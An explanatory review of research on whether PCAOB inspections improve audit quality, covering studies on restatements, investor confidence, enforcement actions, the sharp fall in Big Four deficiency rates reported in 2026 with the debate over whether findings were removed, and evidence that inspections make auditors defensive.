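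A study can easily miss a real improvement when its proxy for audit quality is rare. Suppose 10 of 500 companies restate their accounts in a typical year. If inspections prevented two of those restatements, the drop would be hard to detect, because chance alone often changes the number by three. The earlier studies are therefore only weak evidence that inspections achieved nothing. But positive results are easier to publish than null ones, so the published studies may overstate the benefits.

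Average audit quality can also rise without any auditor improving, if weaker firms leave the market. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms led small, low-quality firms to stop auditing public companies.

### Did investors trust the accounts more?

Inspections could make investors more confident in audited accounts without improving the audits, or improve the audits without investors noticing. Research on share prices therefore addresses a different question from research on audit hours or restatements.

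Gipper and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly investors reacted to companies' profits. If a company reports more profit than analysts forecast, its share price should rise further when investors trust the figure. The researchers estimated the earnings response coefficient, which is how much the share price changed for each unit of surprise in profit, over the three days around the announcement and adjusted for the market.

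The researchers used the gradual start of PCAOB inspections to separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms. The board carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full inspections of the large firms from 2004. The researchers compared those firms' American clients with foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board had not yet begun to inspect. The main sample had 4,289 American-audited companies and 579 foreign ones.

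Before the new regime, a 1% surprise in profit moved an American company's share price by about 3.7%. In the researchers' most conservative estimate, inspections raised this to about 4.4%, an increase of roughly 19.5%. The increase was not significant right after the limited inspections and became clearer after the full ones. It was stronger among companies exempt from the new internal control audits and was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, so neither those audits nor Andersen's collapse explains the increase well.

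The PCAOB spread its first inspections of smaller audit firms over three years, so the researchers could also make a comparison without foreign companies. Companies whose auditors had already been inspected showed a similar increase relative to those whose auditors were still waiting for their first inspection. This sample was much smaller, with 1,338 yearly observations.

The results on investors' confidence are fairly convincing, but their strength depended on how the researchers handled extreme surprises. Some versions that adjusted for fixed differences between companies showed a smaller or insignificant effect until the researchers added more years. They could not separate the effect of inspections from that of other parts of the new regime, such as penalties, and did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an economic adviser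 to it, though the board did not fund the study.

*Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a recent working paper by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, examines how investors react to inspection reports. Investors can often guess which companies an anonymous report covers if the audit firm has only a few public clients. These companies' share prices rose after a report without deficiencies and fell after one with deficiencies. Investors evidently find the reports useful when they can connect them to a company, which supports the argument for publishing the companies' names.

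Companies also seem to benefit from a good report on their auditor. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, Shroff (2019) studied companies outside the United States that were not themselves under SEC or PCAOB rules but whose auditors the PCAOB inspected because of other clients. Shroff matched them with similar companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not inspect. After a report without deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger for companies that had trouble raising money and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

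The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft put the new capital after a clean report at 0.9% of assets, according to *The Consequences of Auditing the Auditors* (2017), an article from CAIA, an association of investment professionals. The design also assumes that auditors improved their work for clients the PCAOB could not inspect. Krishnan, Krishnan and Song, whom Gipper and colleagues cite, raise some doubt about this. They found that after an auditor's first PCAOB inspection, investors relied more on the accounts of its US-listed clients than on those of its other clients.

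In a draft paper, Shroff (2015) tried to use timing to separate the effect of inspections on the quality of companies' accounts from their effect on investors' confidence. Inspections should change the quality of the accounts when they take place, and investors' beliefs later, when the results are published. The 2019 results concern clean reports, so they are better evidence that companies benefit from investors' confidence than that inspections improved their audits.

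Studies differ on how lenders respond to inspections. Shroff found some evidence that inspections led to more financial covenants, the loan terms that let a lender act if the borrower's accounts breach agreed limits. *Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* reports fewer and looser covenants where the PCAOB had access to auditors. More accurate accounts could explain either result, because they make covenants more reliable but may also make lenders feel less need for them.

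### Did punishing auditors improve their work?

Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang collected every PCAOB enforcement action from 2005 to 2015 and tested whether other auditors improved after each action became public. They counted an audit as low quality if the company later had to restate its accounts. They found no general improvement, according to Walker's *On Closer Inspection*, an article on the study in a Baylor University magazine.

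The researchers did find narrower effects. Small firms had fewer bad audits after the board punished another small firm in the same metropolitan area. Offices of large firms did not respond to local cases but improved after the board punished another office of their own firm. Both kinds of firm apparently paid attention to cases close to their own work, and responded more when the press covered a case more. Keeping charges secret until a case ends would therefore have another drawback, because it delays that coverage.

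These narrower results need more caution than the overall one, because some groups may appear to improve by chance when researchers divide firms by size and location. The researchers also had few cases involving large firms, since the PCAOB censured Big Four firms in the United States only three times between 2004 and March 2016. The study ends before the board's fines rose sharply in the 2020s, so it cannot show whether larger penalties would have had a wider effect.

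The PCAOB's 2007 disciplinary order against Deloitte hurt the firm's business. Boone, Khurana and Raman compared Deloitte with the other Big Four firms in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015). In the three years after the order, Deloitte found it harder to keep clients and win new ones, and its fees grew more slowly. But they found little or no evidence that its audits differed in quality from its rivals', before or after the order.

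Deloitte may have had little left to fix by then, because the order concerned an audit of 2003 accounts. Its rivals may also have learned from the case, so comparing Deloitte with them could hide any improvement. The simplest reading is that the order cost Deloitte money but did not measurably change its audits.

Clients also reacted when the PCAOB released criticisms from a 2007 report about Deloitte's quality control over its audits of income tax accounts. *The effect of disclosing audit quality control deficiencies* reports that Deloitte's audit clients then became 17% less likely to buy tax services from the firm, compared with clients of other large firms. The drop was greater among companies with more complex tax planning. This shows that clients took the criticism seriously, but not whether Deloitte's audits improved.

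More recent evidence comes from cases in which regulators in the United States and Canada punished several large firms after staff cheated on ethics exams or internal training tests. At PwC Canada, more than 1,200 people were involved. Guo studied eight such cases in *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals*, using data on US-listed companies from 2004 to 2023.

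After the sanctions, the firms issued more adverse control opinions, including to clients that later restated their accounts. They also lost more clients and charged higher fees. Guo attributes the higher fees to extra audit work. Other auditors in the same country improved too, but firms in the same international network did not.

The cheating was not directly connected to any particular audit, so Guo's results suggest that a sanction can make a whole firm more careful. But the study covers only eight cases, and a firm under investigation may change its training, leaders and audit methods all at once. It is hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of changes the firm would have made anyway once the cheating was discovered.

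## What does a falling deficiency rate show?

The deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency, is the most widely used measure of how auditors perform in PCAOB inspections. For the Big Four combined, it fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for each of the six largest firms, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the counts for 2025.

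| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

All six firms improved, but inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton. These two firms' rates are also less precise. Inspectors reviewed only 27 Grant Thornton audits, so one audit moves that firm's rate by almost four points.

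In October 2026 the PCAOB's staff published results for every group of firms. They cover 780 public-company audits at 143 firms, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. (The higher totals that a board member gave in May may have included audits of brokers and dealers.)

| Group of firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
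| The six largest US firms | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Logothetis, the board's chairman, said it was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

### A fall in America and a rise elsewhere

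The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members each year about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks, which include the Big Four. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions contributed to the 2025 survey. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose every year to reach 35% in 2025.

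Regulators run their own inspections and may count findings differently, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the American 13%, but the trends are easier to compare. The PCAOB is a member of IFIAR, so the global figure includes its improving results, and the rise elsewhere was probably steeper than the global rise. The PCAOB's own inspectors also found slightly more deficient audits at foreign members of the networks in 2025.

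Whatever improved the American firms' results did not have the same effect on foreign firms that share their names and networks. The cause could be something the American firms did or something the American regulator did.

### Four ways the rate could have fallen

The audits may have improved. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) credits larger firms with more in-person teamwork, better training for junior staff, stronger national offices and closer supervision of audits. The firms made many of these changes in 2023, and the benefits could have kept growing. EY attributes the drop in its deficiency rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent.

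Part of the fall also reversed an earlier rise. Ho (2025) reports in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* that the Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Deloitte had a lower rate in 2020 than its recent 5%, with inspectors faulting two of its 53 audits. An 8% rate is therefore less surprising than the fall from 26% suggests.

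The rate may instead have fallen because inspectors chose less risky audits. In 2024 they expected to put 37% of the audits selected for risk into Part I.A, compared with 19% of those selected at random. Selecting a larger share at random would therefore lower the rate even if no auditor improved.

This effect is probably too small to explain EY's results. In 2024, inspectors faulted 17 of the 48 EY audits they picked for risk and one of the other 16. If those two rates had stayed the same in 2025 but inspectors had picked only half of the 64 audits for risk, they would still have faulted about 13, or 21%. However, inspectors may also have changed which companies they considered risky or which parts of each audit they read, and the calculation doesn't account for either.

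A third possibility is that inspectors became more lenient. They find something wrong with most audits, so the rate depends heavily on which faults they consider serious enough for Part I.A. Of the audits they picked at random in 2024, 76% had at least one deficiency of some kind, up from 67% the year before. But the share they expected to put in Part I.A fell from 39% to 19%.

This means that a modest change in what counts as serious could halve the deficiency rate. It does not prove leniency, because in 2024 the staff also began making certain checks on every audit they inspected, which could have turned up more minor breaches.

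Finally, inspectors may have reported as many problems as before, but the board or the SEC removed some. The published rate would then fall even if neither the audits nor the inspectors had changed.

### The argument that the results are too good

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel, suspects that someone removed findings. He made his case in September in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog.

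Kramer begins with the size of the fall. Improvement usually slows as a rate gets closer to zero, but the Big Four's deficiency rate fell faster, reaching 8% for 2025. If the trend since 2022 had continued, it would have been 17%. Leaving out 2022, when the rate was the same as in 2023, gives a steeper trend and a forecast of 14%.

Kramer also found it odd that the board said so little. In March 2025 the PCAOB published the previous year's reports in record time, with a press release and a staff study on the improvement. In August 2026 it published much better results without such a study. The October update, published after Kramer wrote, supplied some of what was missing, but the board still had no explanation for the improvement.

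Kramer's most specific clue is the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four were dated February 26, 2025. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's reports were dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Two board members had joined in February, but Kramer doubts that their need to learn the job explains the delay, because they were ready to approve two of the reports nine weeks before the last one. He also doubts that the staff would have needed so long to resolve technical questions about a few findings.

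Kramer considers the two remaining explanations plausible. Firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings from the draft reports, or persuaded the SEC to overturn them afterwards. He thinks the first is more likely, because no versions of the reports appeared with passages redacted pending an SEC review. EY's report came out last and showed the largest improvement, and the board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm's report.

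He admits this is "piling one speculation on top of another" about a secret process. But he finds it even more speculative to assume that all four firms improved this much at the same time purely through better auditing.

### Could EY have been lucky?

Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce EY's improvement about once in 6,000 times, and the Big Four's combined improvement once in 14,000. He did the arithmetic with Claude, an AI model, and checked it himself.

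Inspectors faulted 18 of 64 EY audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. If nothing had changed between the years, and chance alone determined which year each of the 21 deficient audits fell in, the probability of three or fewer falling in 2025 would be about 1 in 3,600. A common shortcut, approximating the spread of results with a bell curve, gives about 1 in 5,800, close to Kramer's figure.

Both versions slightly overstate the case, because Kramer singled out EY after seeing that it had improved the most, and any of the four firms could have had a lucky year. Allowing for that, the odds would still be only about 1 in 900.

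But Kramer argues that the firms improved by more than their earlier progress would predict, and these odds test only whether they improved at all. To test his argument, suppose the Big Four's true rate had fallen to 14%, as the steeper trend predicts. Inspectors would then have expected to fault about 36 of the 256 audits they reviewed, but they faulted 20. The chance of 20 or fewer is roughly 1 in 600. That is still small, but the 14% comes from a line through only two points, so the exact odds deserve little weight.

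### What the argument cannot show

Ruling out luck as the cause of a falling deficiency rate does not favor any of the other explanations. The odds that the fall happened by chance would be the same whether auditing had greatly improved or the board had quietly removed findings.

The dates are weak evidence too. Deloitte's report was one of the first two, yet its rate fell to 5%, the same as EY's. If a late date suggests that a firm got findings removed, Deloitte must have reached 5% some other way or persuaded the board more quickly. The board would also have had to clear many audits, between 16 and 24 across the four firms, to bring the rate down to 8% from the 14% or 17% predicted from Kramer's trends.

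The fall was also visible before the new leaders arrived. In September 2025, while inspections were still under way, the acting chair, George Botic, told Ho that the board could say "with certainty" that it expected lower rates at the six largest firms. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* dismisses the idea that the new board fudged the numbers, because its members took office after the 2025 inspections. That timing is a good reason to doubt that they influenced the fieldwork, but it does not rule out that they changed the reports, which are dated from May to July 2026.

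The deficiency rate fell much further at the American firms outside the Big Four that the board inspects every year, from 52% to 18%, than at the Big Four. This fits better with a real improvement, or with leniency towards American firms in general, than with favors for the largest and most politically influential firms, which are Kramer's main worry. The comparison is imperfect because firms join and leave the group outside the Big Four that is inspected every year.

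On this evidence, audits at the largest firms probably improved in 2025, but it is unknown how much of the fall from 20% to 8% came from better auditing.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, said in August that the results show firms "making meaningful progress" on problems from earlier inspections. In the same statement, it warned that the results may not be representative of a firm's audits or comparable from one year to the next. If that warning is right, the results are weaker evidence of progress.

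### Missing evidence and wrong accounts

Even an accurate deficiency rate would not show investors how often auditors approve false accounts, because it measures how often evidence was missing in a sample made up mostly of risky audits. All deficient audits also count equally, so PwC's Issuer C, with four deficiencies, adds no more to the rate than an audit with one.

Teitelbaum (2024) makes this case in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?*, written for the Center for Audit Quality, where she works. From 2009 to 2022, inspectors reviewed 4,668 audits at the American firms they inspect every year and found 1,451 (31%) deficient. Only 37 of the 4,668 audits (less than 1%) led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company tells investors they can no longer rely on its earlier accounts.

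Restatements and deficiency rates can also move in opposite directions. Restatements of all kinds fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, while the PCAOB's deficiency rates rose in the last few years of that period. Teitelbaum concludes that nobody should judge audit quality by deficiency rates alone.

This conclusion is sound, but she goes further and says that the inspection process confirmed the firms' opinions 99% of the time. Inspectors who never see the company's books cannot confirm that an opinion is correct, and an error may stay hidden after they leave. Deciding whether an error is serious enough to require a restatement also takes some judgment, and both the company and its auditor would rather avoid a restatement.

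Estimates of how many errors stay hidden vary enormously. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, in *The State of Audit Quality*, review several:

- Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose accounts came under much closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed. They estimated that 41% of companies were materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.
- Zakolyukina (2018) used a mathematical model of chief executives' incentives, which implied that between 2% and 22% of them misstate earnings each year. The amounts were small, inflating the value of the whole market by less than 1%.
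- Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025) surveyed executives anonymously. When they asked directly about fraud in the accounts over the past five years, nobody admitted it. When they used a method that mixes the question in with harmless ones, so that no individual answer reveals anything, the estimate rose to 12.4%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 24%.

Doxey and colleagues doubt that hidden errors are common, because auditors, regulators, journalists and short sellers all have reasons to look for them. They also point to the letters in which the SEC questions companies about their filings. One study of 6,702 cases in which a company received such letters about a year's filings could connect only 211 restatements to them. But both the SEC's questions and a PCAOB inspection could miss a well-hidden error.

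### Do deficient audits turn out worse?

If deficiencies were only about paperwork, they would be unrelated to errors in the accounts. Aobdia tested this in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* by comparing fifteen academic measures of audit quality with the results of PCAOB inspections and audit firms' internal inspections of individual audits.

Three of the fifteen measures were significantly related to both sets of verdicts: whether the company later restated its accounts, whether its profit reached or passed zero, and how much the audit cost. (Managers have a strong motive to turn a small loss into a small profit, so researchers treat results just above zero as a warning sign.) Seven measures were related to only one set, and five to neither.

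The result for restatements is the most useful because it connects the inspectors' findings to errors that someone later had to correct. It is compatible with Teitelbaum's figures. If 300 of 1,000 audits are deficient, and 2% of the deficient audits and 1% of the others lead to a restatement, there will be six restatements in the first group and seven in the second. 294 of the 300 deficient audits will not lead to a restatement, even though a deficiency doubles the risk.

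A falling deficiency rate is therefore some evidence that investors face fewer hidden errors, provided inspectors keep applying the same standard. The five measures that matched neither set of verdicts are a problem for researchers as well as regulators, because a study using one of them may find no improvement where inspectors would see a lot.

### Judging auditors by whether they were right

Doxey and colleagues would judge auditors mainly by how accurately and reliably they identify serious errors, rather than by the audit process. By that measure, American audits look very good. About 8.5% of audited accounts for 2005 later needed a Big R restatement, but the share was below 5% by 2007 and has been around 1% to 2% in recent years. The researchers compare these rates with 5%, a common rule of thumb for an acceptable risk of a wrong opinion. They estimate that investors lose an average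 of about $25 a year per $100,000 of shares to announcements of these restatements.

To find out whether clients want accuracy, the researchers asked 17 audit committee members to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. The teams differed in the accuracy of their last ten opinions, their inspection record, communication with the client and three other features. Accuracy had the most influence on the choices, but its lead over good communication was not statistically significant. When the more accurate team was worse in every other way, only five of the 17 chose it.

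In separate interviews, 19 of 20 committee members said that audit quality was high. The members are experienced, but they have some reason to think well of auditors because they choose and oversee them.

The main objection is that an auditor could meet the 5% benchmark without doing any work. If 97 out of 100 companies would publish correct accounts without an audit, an auditor who approved all 100 without opening a file would be right 97% of the time. Doxey and colleagues reply that people object to such an auditor because they expect mistakes later, so accuracy is still what matters. But in this example, measuring accuracy would not expose the auditor even over many years, because the companies, not the auditor, are responsible for the correct accounts.

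IFIAR gives a similar reason for inspecting the audit process. Management is primarily responsible for the accounts, so a count of errors in them mainly measures how well management prepared them. Regulators check whether the auditor did the work that would have caught a serious error if there had been one.

Restatements are unlikely to settle the dispute over the 2025 inspections either. Serious errors go uncorrected for about a year and a half on average, so some errors in the accounts for 2024 may only now be coming to light. Deficient audits also rarely lead to restatements. From 2004 to 2021, according to figures that Doxey and colleagues cite, inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits, and the process uncovered 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits. If the board did clear as many as 24 deficient audits in 2026, the result would probably be only one extra restatement,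 which would go unnoticed among the hundreds that companies announce each year.

The draft inspection reports would be a much better test. The PCAOB allows audit firms to share confidential details of their inspections with their clients' audit committees. Kramer suggests that committees ask their auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and request the inspectors' comment forms for any finding that was removed. Investors would still depend on the committees to tell them what they learned, unless Congress demanded the documents itself, which Kramer believes it could do.

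## Did inspections make auditors defensive?

Inspections made auditors somewhat defensive. Auditors wrote more and put more work into the audits and accounts they expected inspectors to read. There is weaker evidence that they thought less carefully, and almost none that inspections drove experienced people out of the profession.

Defensive auditing means choosing or documenting audit work to survive a later review rather than to find errors in the accounts. Chen, the invented auditor whose 40-page memo left out the past growth rate, may have been auditing defensively. An auditor who does extra work out of fear isn't, if the work also makes the audit more likely to catch an error. Critics of inspections make five separate claims:

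- Auditors document too much.
- They tick boxes instead of thinking critically.
- They move effort to the audits and accounts that inspectors are likely to choose.
- They avoid new methods that inspectors might question.
- Experienced auditors leave because of the pressure.

### What auditors told researchers

*PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews with auditors of various ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The auditors saw inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury. They thought inspections had improved audits, but described excessive documentation and a "box ticking" approach that left less room for critical thinking. The researchers call such habits "functionally stupid". Some auditors feared that concentrating on audit procedure at the expense of the accounting rules had made them better at auditing but worse at accounting.

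Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019), in *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced auditors and used the slippery slope framework, a theory that people obey an authority because they trust it or because they fear its power. The auditors considered the PCAOB powerful but did not trust it much. They had changed their procedures a lot to get a clean inspection report, and the researchers concluded that the auditors complied out of fear rather than agreement. Some also weighed the costs of complying against the benefits, so they might comply less if the costs rose.

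Australian audit partners gave a similar account. Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018) found in *Public Oversight of Audit Firms* that partners thought their regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had moved from cooperation towards coercion. Firms responded by making more checklists mandatory, because a completed checklist is proof of compliance. The researchers spoke to four regulators and 11 partners in 2012 and 2013, according to Monash Business School's *Regulator's tough love is a slippery slope*. Partners complained that if a step was not in the file, inspectors assumed nobody had taken it.

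Inspections take up auditors' time and money and sometimes keep them from being promoted, so auditors have reason to complain. But they gain nothing by telling a researcher that they tick boxes, or that inspections improved their audits, so both admissions deserve some weight. The interviews can't show how much critical thinking declined, because nobody measured it beforehand, and they cover inspections in the 2010s, not today's.

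### Paperwork and critical thinking

Auditors clearly document more than they used to, as inspectors in the international survey also reported. It is harder to tell whether the extra documentation is excessive.

One test of whether auditors became defensive is whether their extra work improved the companies' accounts. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, an early version of Aobdia and Petacchi's study of firms' own inspections, found that audit teams worked harder before an internal inspection and after a bad rating, but that the client's accounts improved only if the firm's inspection program was effective. Aobdia and Petacchi concluded that under weak programs the extra hours probably went into excessive documentation. They studied firms' own reviewers, but public inspectors may well have the same effect if they check only that the paperwork is complete.

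Inspections aren't the only reason auditors write defensively. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, asked experienced auditors to divide their time among several clients and then among tasks. They planned more work for a client when the PCAOB was likely to inspect the audit. But the auditors who shifted time from reviewing the accounts to documentation were those about to hand the client over to another partner, as American law requires after five years. They may have done so because the next partner would inherit the file.

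Winn also asked how large a correction the auditors would propose after finding an error. The risk of an inspection did not affect their answers, so fear of inspectors apparently made auditors work harder without making them tougher with management.

Documentation can also improve an auditor's thinking. The PCAOB requires the file to include evidence against the conclusion, and an auditor who has to write that evidence down must first look for it. If Chen had followed the rule, he would have had to explain in the memo why a business growing at 3% would start to grow at 6%. With a checklist, Chen could have ticked a box for "considered growth rate" without giving a reason. Inspectors can also fairly reply to the Australian partners that, without documentation, they have no way to know whether the auditor questioned management.

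Robert Conway, a retired Big Four partner who once led a PCAOB regional office, thinks inspectors have drawn attention away from the accounting. In Going Concern's *The Truth About Public Accounting, Part III*, he repeats a partner's story that five inspectors spent three weeks on an audit with complex accounting and asked only about internal controls. In the 2016 to 2019 inspections, the PCAOB found nearly twice as many deficiencies in the Big Four's audits of controls as in their audits of the accounts.

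Conway also counted the Big Four clients that restated their accounts because of an inspection. There were 14 in the inspections of 2012 to 2015 and three in the next four years, a drop of 79%, while restatements in general fell by 29%. He suspects that inspectors prefer findings about controls because the SEC has the last word on accounting and might embarrass them by siding with the auditor. With so few cases, it is also possible that the accounts of Big Four clients simply improved faster than others. But if inspectors do mostly ask about controls, that would help explain why junior auditors learn controls better than accounting.

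### Effort follows the inspector

Auditors can only favor the audits that inspectors will choose if they can guess which ones those are. Many try. In a study published in 2013, Houston and Stefaniak reported on a survey of 107 partners at large American firms, all of whom had been through at least one PCAOB inspection. Most tried to predict which of their audits would come next, as Bhaskar recounts in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*

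Firms' internal inspections are even easier to predict. Aobdia and Petacchi found that partners knew roughly when they would be inspected and which of their audits the firm would pick. The audit team immediately went back to its old level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on that client for several years after a bad one.

Auditors also shift effort within a single audit. *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024) asked 182 experienced auditors to plan the hours for each of a company's accounts. Some read that inspectors were likely to look at trade receivables, the money customers owe, and others read that this was unlikely. The risk of an error in receivables was the same for both groups.

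The auditors who expected an inspection planned about seven more hours on receivables, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study. They took hours away from other accounts, including some with a high risk of error. This is a fairly clear case of defensive auditing, because nothing had changed except who might read the file. However, the auditors were only planning an audit of an imaginary company, and a real team could add hours to other accounts if it later found problems there.

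### Bhaskar's experiment with two clients

Bhaskar tested what happens when an auditor has several clients, too little time, and a good idea of which client the inspectors will choose. In the experiment, 105 undergraduates acted as "verifiers" of two assets over 20 rounds. The instructions avoided mentioning auditing, but each asset stood for a client's accounts. In each round, the riskier client had a 40% chance of a serious error and the safer client had a 20% chance.

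Each round had four steps:

1. The student received 1,000 points per client and divided up to six units of effort between the two, with at least one for each. The instructions gave three units per client as the standard. Effort cost points, but it made a warning more likely if the accounts were wrong.
2. The student received a signal for each client that the accounts were right or wrong. The instructions put the reliability of a warning at 90%.
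3. The student approved or rejected the accounts. Rejecting them cost 500 points, which stood for the trouble of disagreeing with a client. Approving wrong accounts cost 6,000 points if the error came to light, and half of these errors did.
4. In one group, a review board had a 50% chance of inspecting one of the student's two clients. When it did, it chose the riskier client 95% of the time. An inspection cost 150 points, plus up to 150 more if the student had put in too little effort. At the end of the session, the experimenter read out everyone's penalties to the room.

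A student who received a warning should have rejected the accounts, because approving them would lose 2,700 points on average (90% × 50% × 6,000), compared with 500 for rejecting them. Bhaskar therefore counted any approval after a warning as a low-quality decision.

The most profitable strategy was the same with or without inspections: three units of effort for each client, and trust the signal. If the two groups behaved differently, the reason had to be psychological rather than financial. Bhaskar left out nine students who had misunderstood the 6,000-point penalty. These are the unadjusted averages for the other 96:

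| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the riskier client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Approvals despite a warning, riskier client | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Approvals despite a warning, safer client | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Inspections clearly raised effort on the riskier client. Effort on the safer client fell slightly, but that could easily be chance. After Bhaskar adjusted for the round and the semester, the share of bad decisions about the safer client was 15.1% with inspections and 7.3% without, a difference that was only marginally significant. The evidence was firmer within the inspected group, where students made bad decisions more often for the safer client (15.1%) than for the riskier one (9.1%). In an earlier version of the experiment, which had 44 students and warnings that were always correct, the share for the safer client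 rose more, from 2.4% to 19.3%.

### Why anxiety might matter

Bhaskar explains this with attentional control theory, which holds that anxious people concentrate on whatever seems threatening and take less care with everything else. On this account, the riskier client seemed threatening, so the students made hasty decisions about the safer one.

After the last round, the students rated how much pressure they had felt and how nervous they had been. Those who felt more pressure over the riskier client were more nervous. In the inspected group, the more nervous students were also more likely to describe a poor strategy for the safer client, such as not following the signal, and students with poor strategies made more bad decisions.

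But inspected students were not significantly more nervous on average than the rest. Because everyone answered at the end, bad results may have made some students nervous, rather than nervousness causing the bad results. This is less likely because Bhaskar found the same pattern after allowing for how much each student had earned.

Lack of time seems to be part of the explanation. When Bhaskar let 42 other students use seven units of effort instead of six, inspections no longer led them to favor the riskier client or make worse decisions about the safer one. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

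The laboratory differed from an audit firm in ways that probably exaggerated the problem. The students knew almost exactly which client the board would choose, and they paid a penalty for anything below maximum effort, even if they met the standard. The review board also looked only at effort, whereas a PCAOB inspector who found an ignored warning in a file would take it very seriously. On the other hand, the students faced only small penalties, while real auditors risk their careers.

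The experiment shows how an inspector who improves one audit could harm another that nobody will check. It does not show that inspections made decisions worse overall, because in the unadjusted figures, bad decisions fell for the riskier client by nearly as much as they rose for the safer one.

### Evidence from real audits, and the case for random selection

Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, looked for the same effect in real audits. They used a model to estimate how likely the PCAOB was to inspect each audit, then compared auditors' work across more than 20,000 company-years from 2010 to 2019.

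Where an inspection was likely, auditors put in more effort, reported more weak controls and were slower to accept that a company had fixed old weaknesses. Fewer of these companies later restated their accounts, so the extra work was not just paperwork. The auditors were also more likely to resign from these clients. When their resources were most stretched, they neglected clients that inspectors were less likely to choose. Wilkins says in the University of Kansas's *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* that this neglect happened in small offices, which can't move staff around as easily.

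As in Bhaskar's study, auditors improved the audits they expected inspectors to read and neglected the others when they were short of time. The main difficulty is that inspectors choose risky audits, so auditors may have worked harder because of the risk. Several tests in the study suggest that inspections had an effect apart from risk.

Choosing more audits at random would make it harder for auditors to guess which ones will be inspected. In Bhaskar's experiment, the safer client had only a 2.5% chance of an inspection in any round, and the riskier client had a 47.5% chance. If the board had picked the client at random in 40% of its inspections, the safer client's chance would have more than quadrupled, to 11.5%, while the riskier client's would have fallen by about a fifth, to 38.5%.

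Wilkins is still skeptical. He says the PCAOB raised the share of audits it chose at random from about 20% before 2020 to nearly 40% in 2021 and 2022 without evidence that the old method was worse. If auditors do better work when they expect an inspection, inspectors should make them expect one on the audits where errors are most likely. Bhaskar also warns that auditors who can't predict inspections may become more anxious. The PCAOB has since moved back towards choosing by risk, at least at PwC, where it picked 12 of 64 audits at random in 2025.

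There is a good case for choosing some audits for inspection at random, but the evidence doesn't support choosing most of them that way. Safer clients suffered mainly when auditors had too little time, which suggests that a firm could also prevent much of the harm by hiring more staff.

### New methods

Many audit firms have invested in data analytics, software that can test every transaction in an account instead of a sample. Auditors are often reluctant to rely on it because they worry that inspectors will second-guess the evidence, according to *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk* (Cao, Duh and colleagues, 2022).

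The researchers tested whether this fear depends on how auditors think about ability. Nankai University's *NKU Scholars Involved in Publishing a Top Accounting Journal* (2022) reports that a high risk of inspection made auditors rely less on the software when they had been prompted to see ability as fixed. Someone who thinks this way may see an inspector's criticism as proof of incompetence and prefer a method nobody will question.

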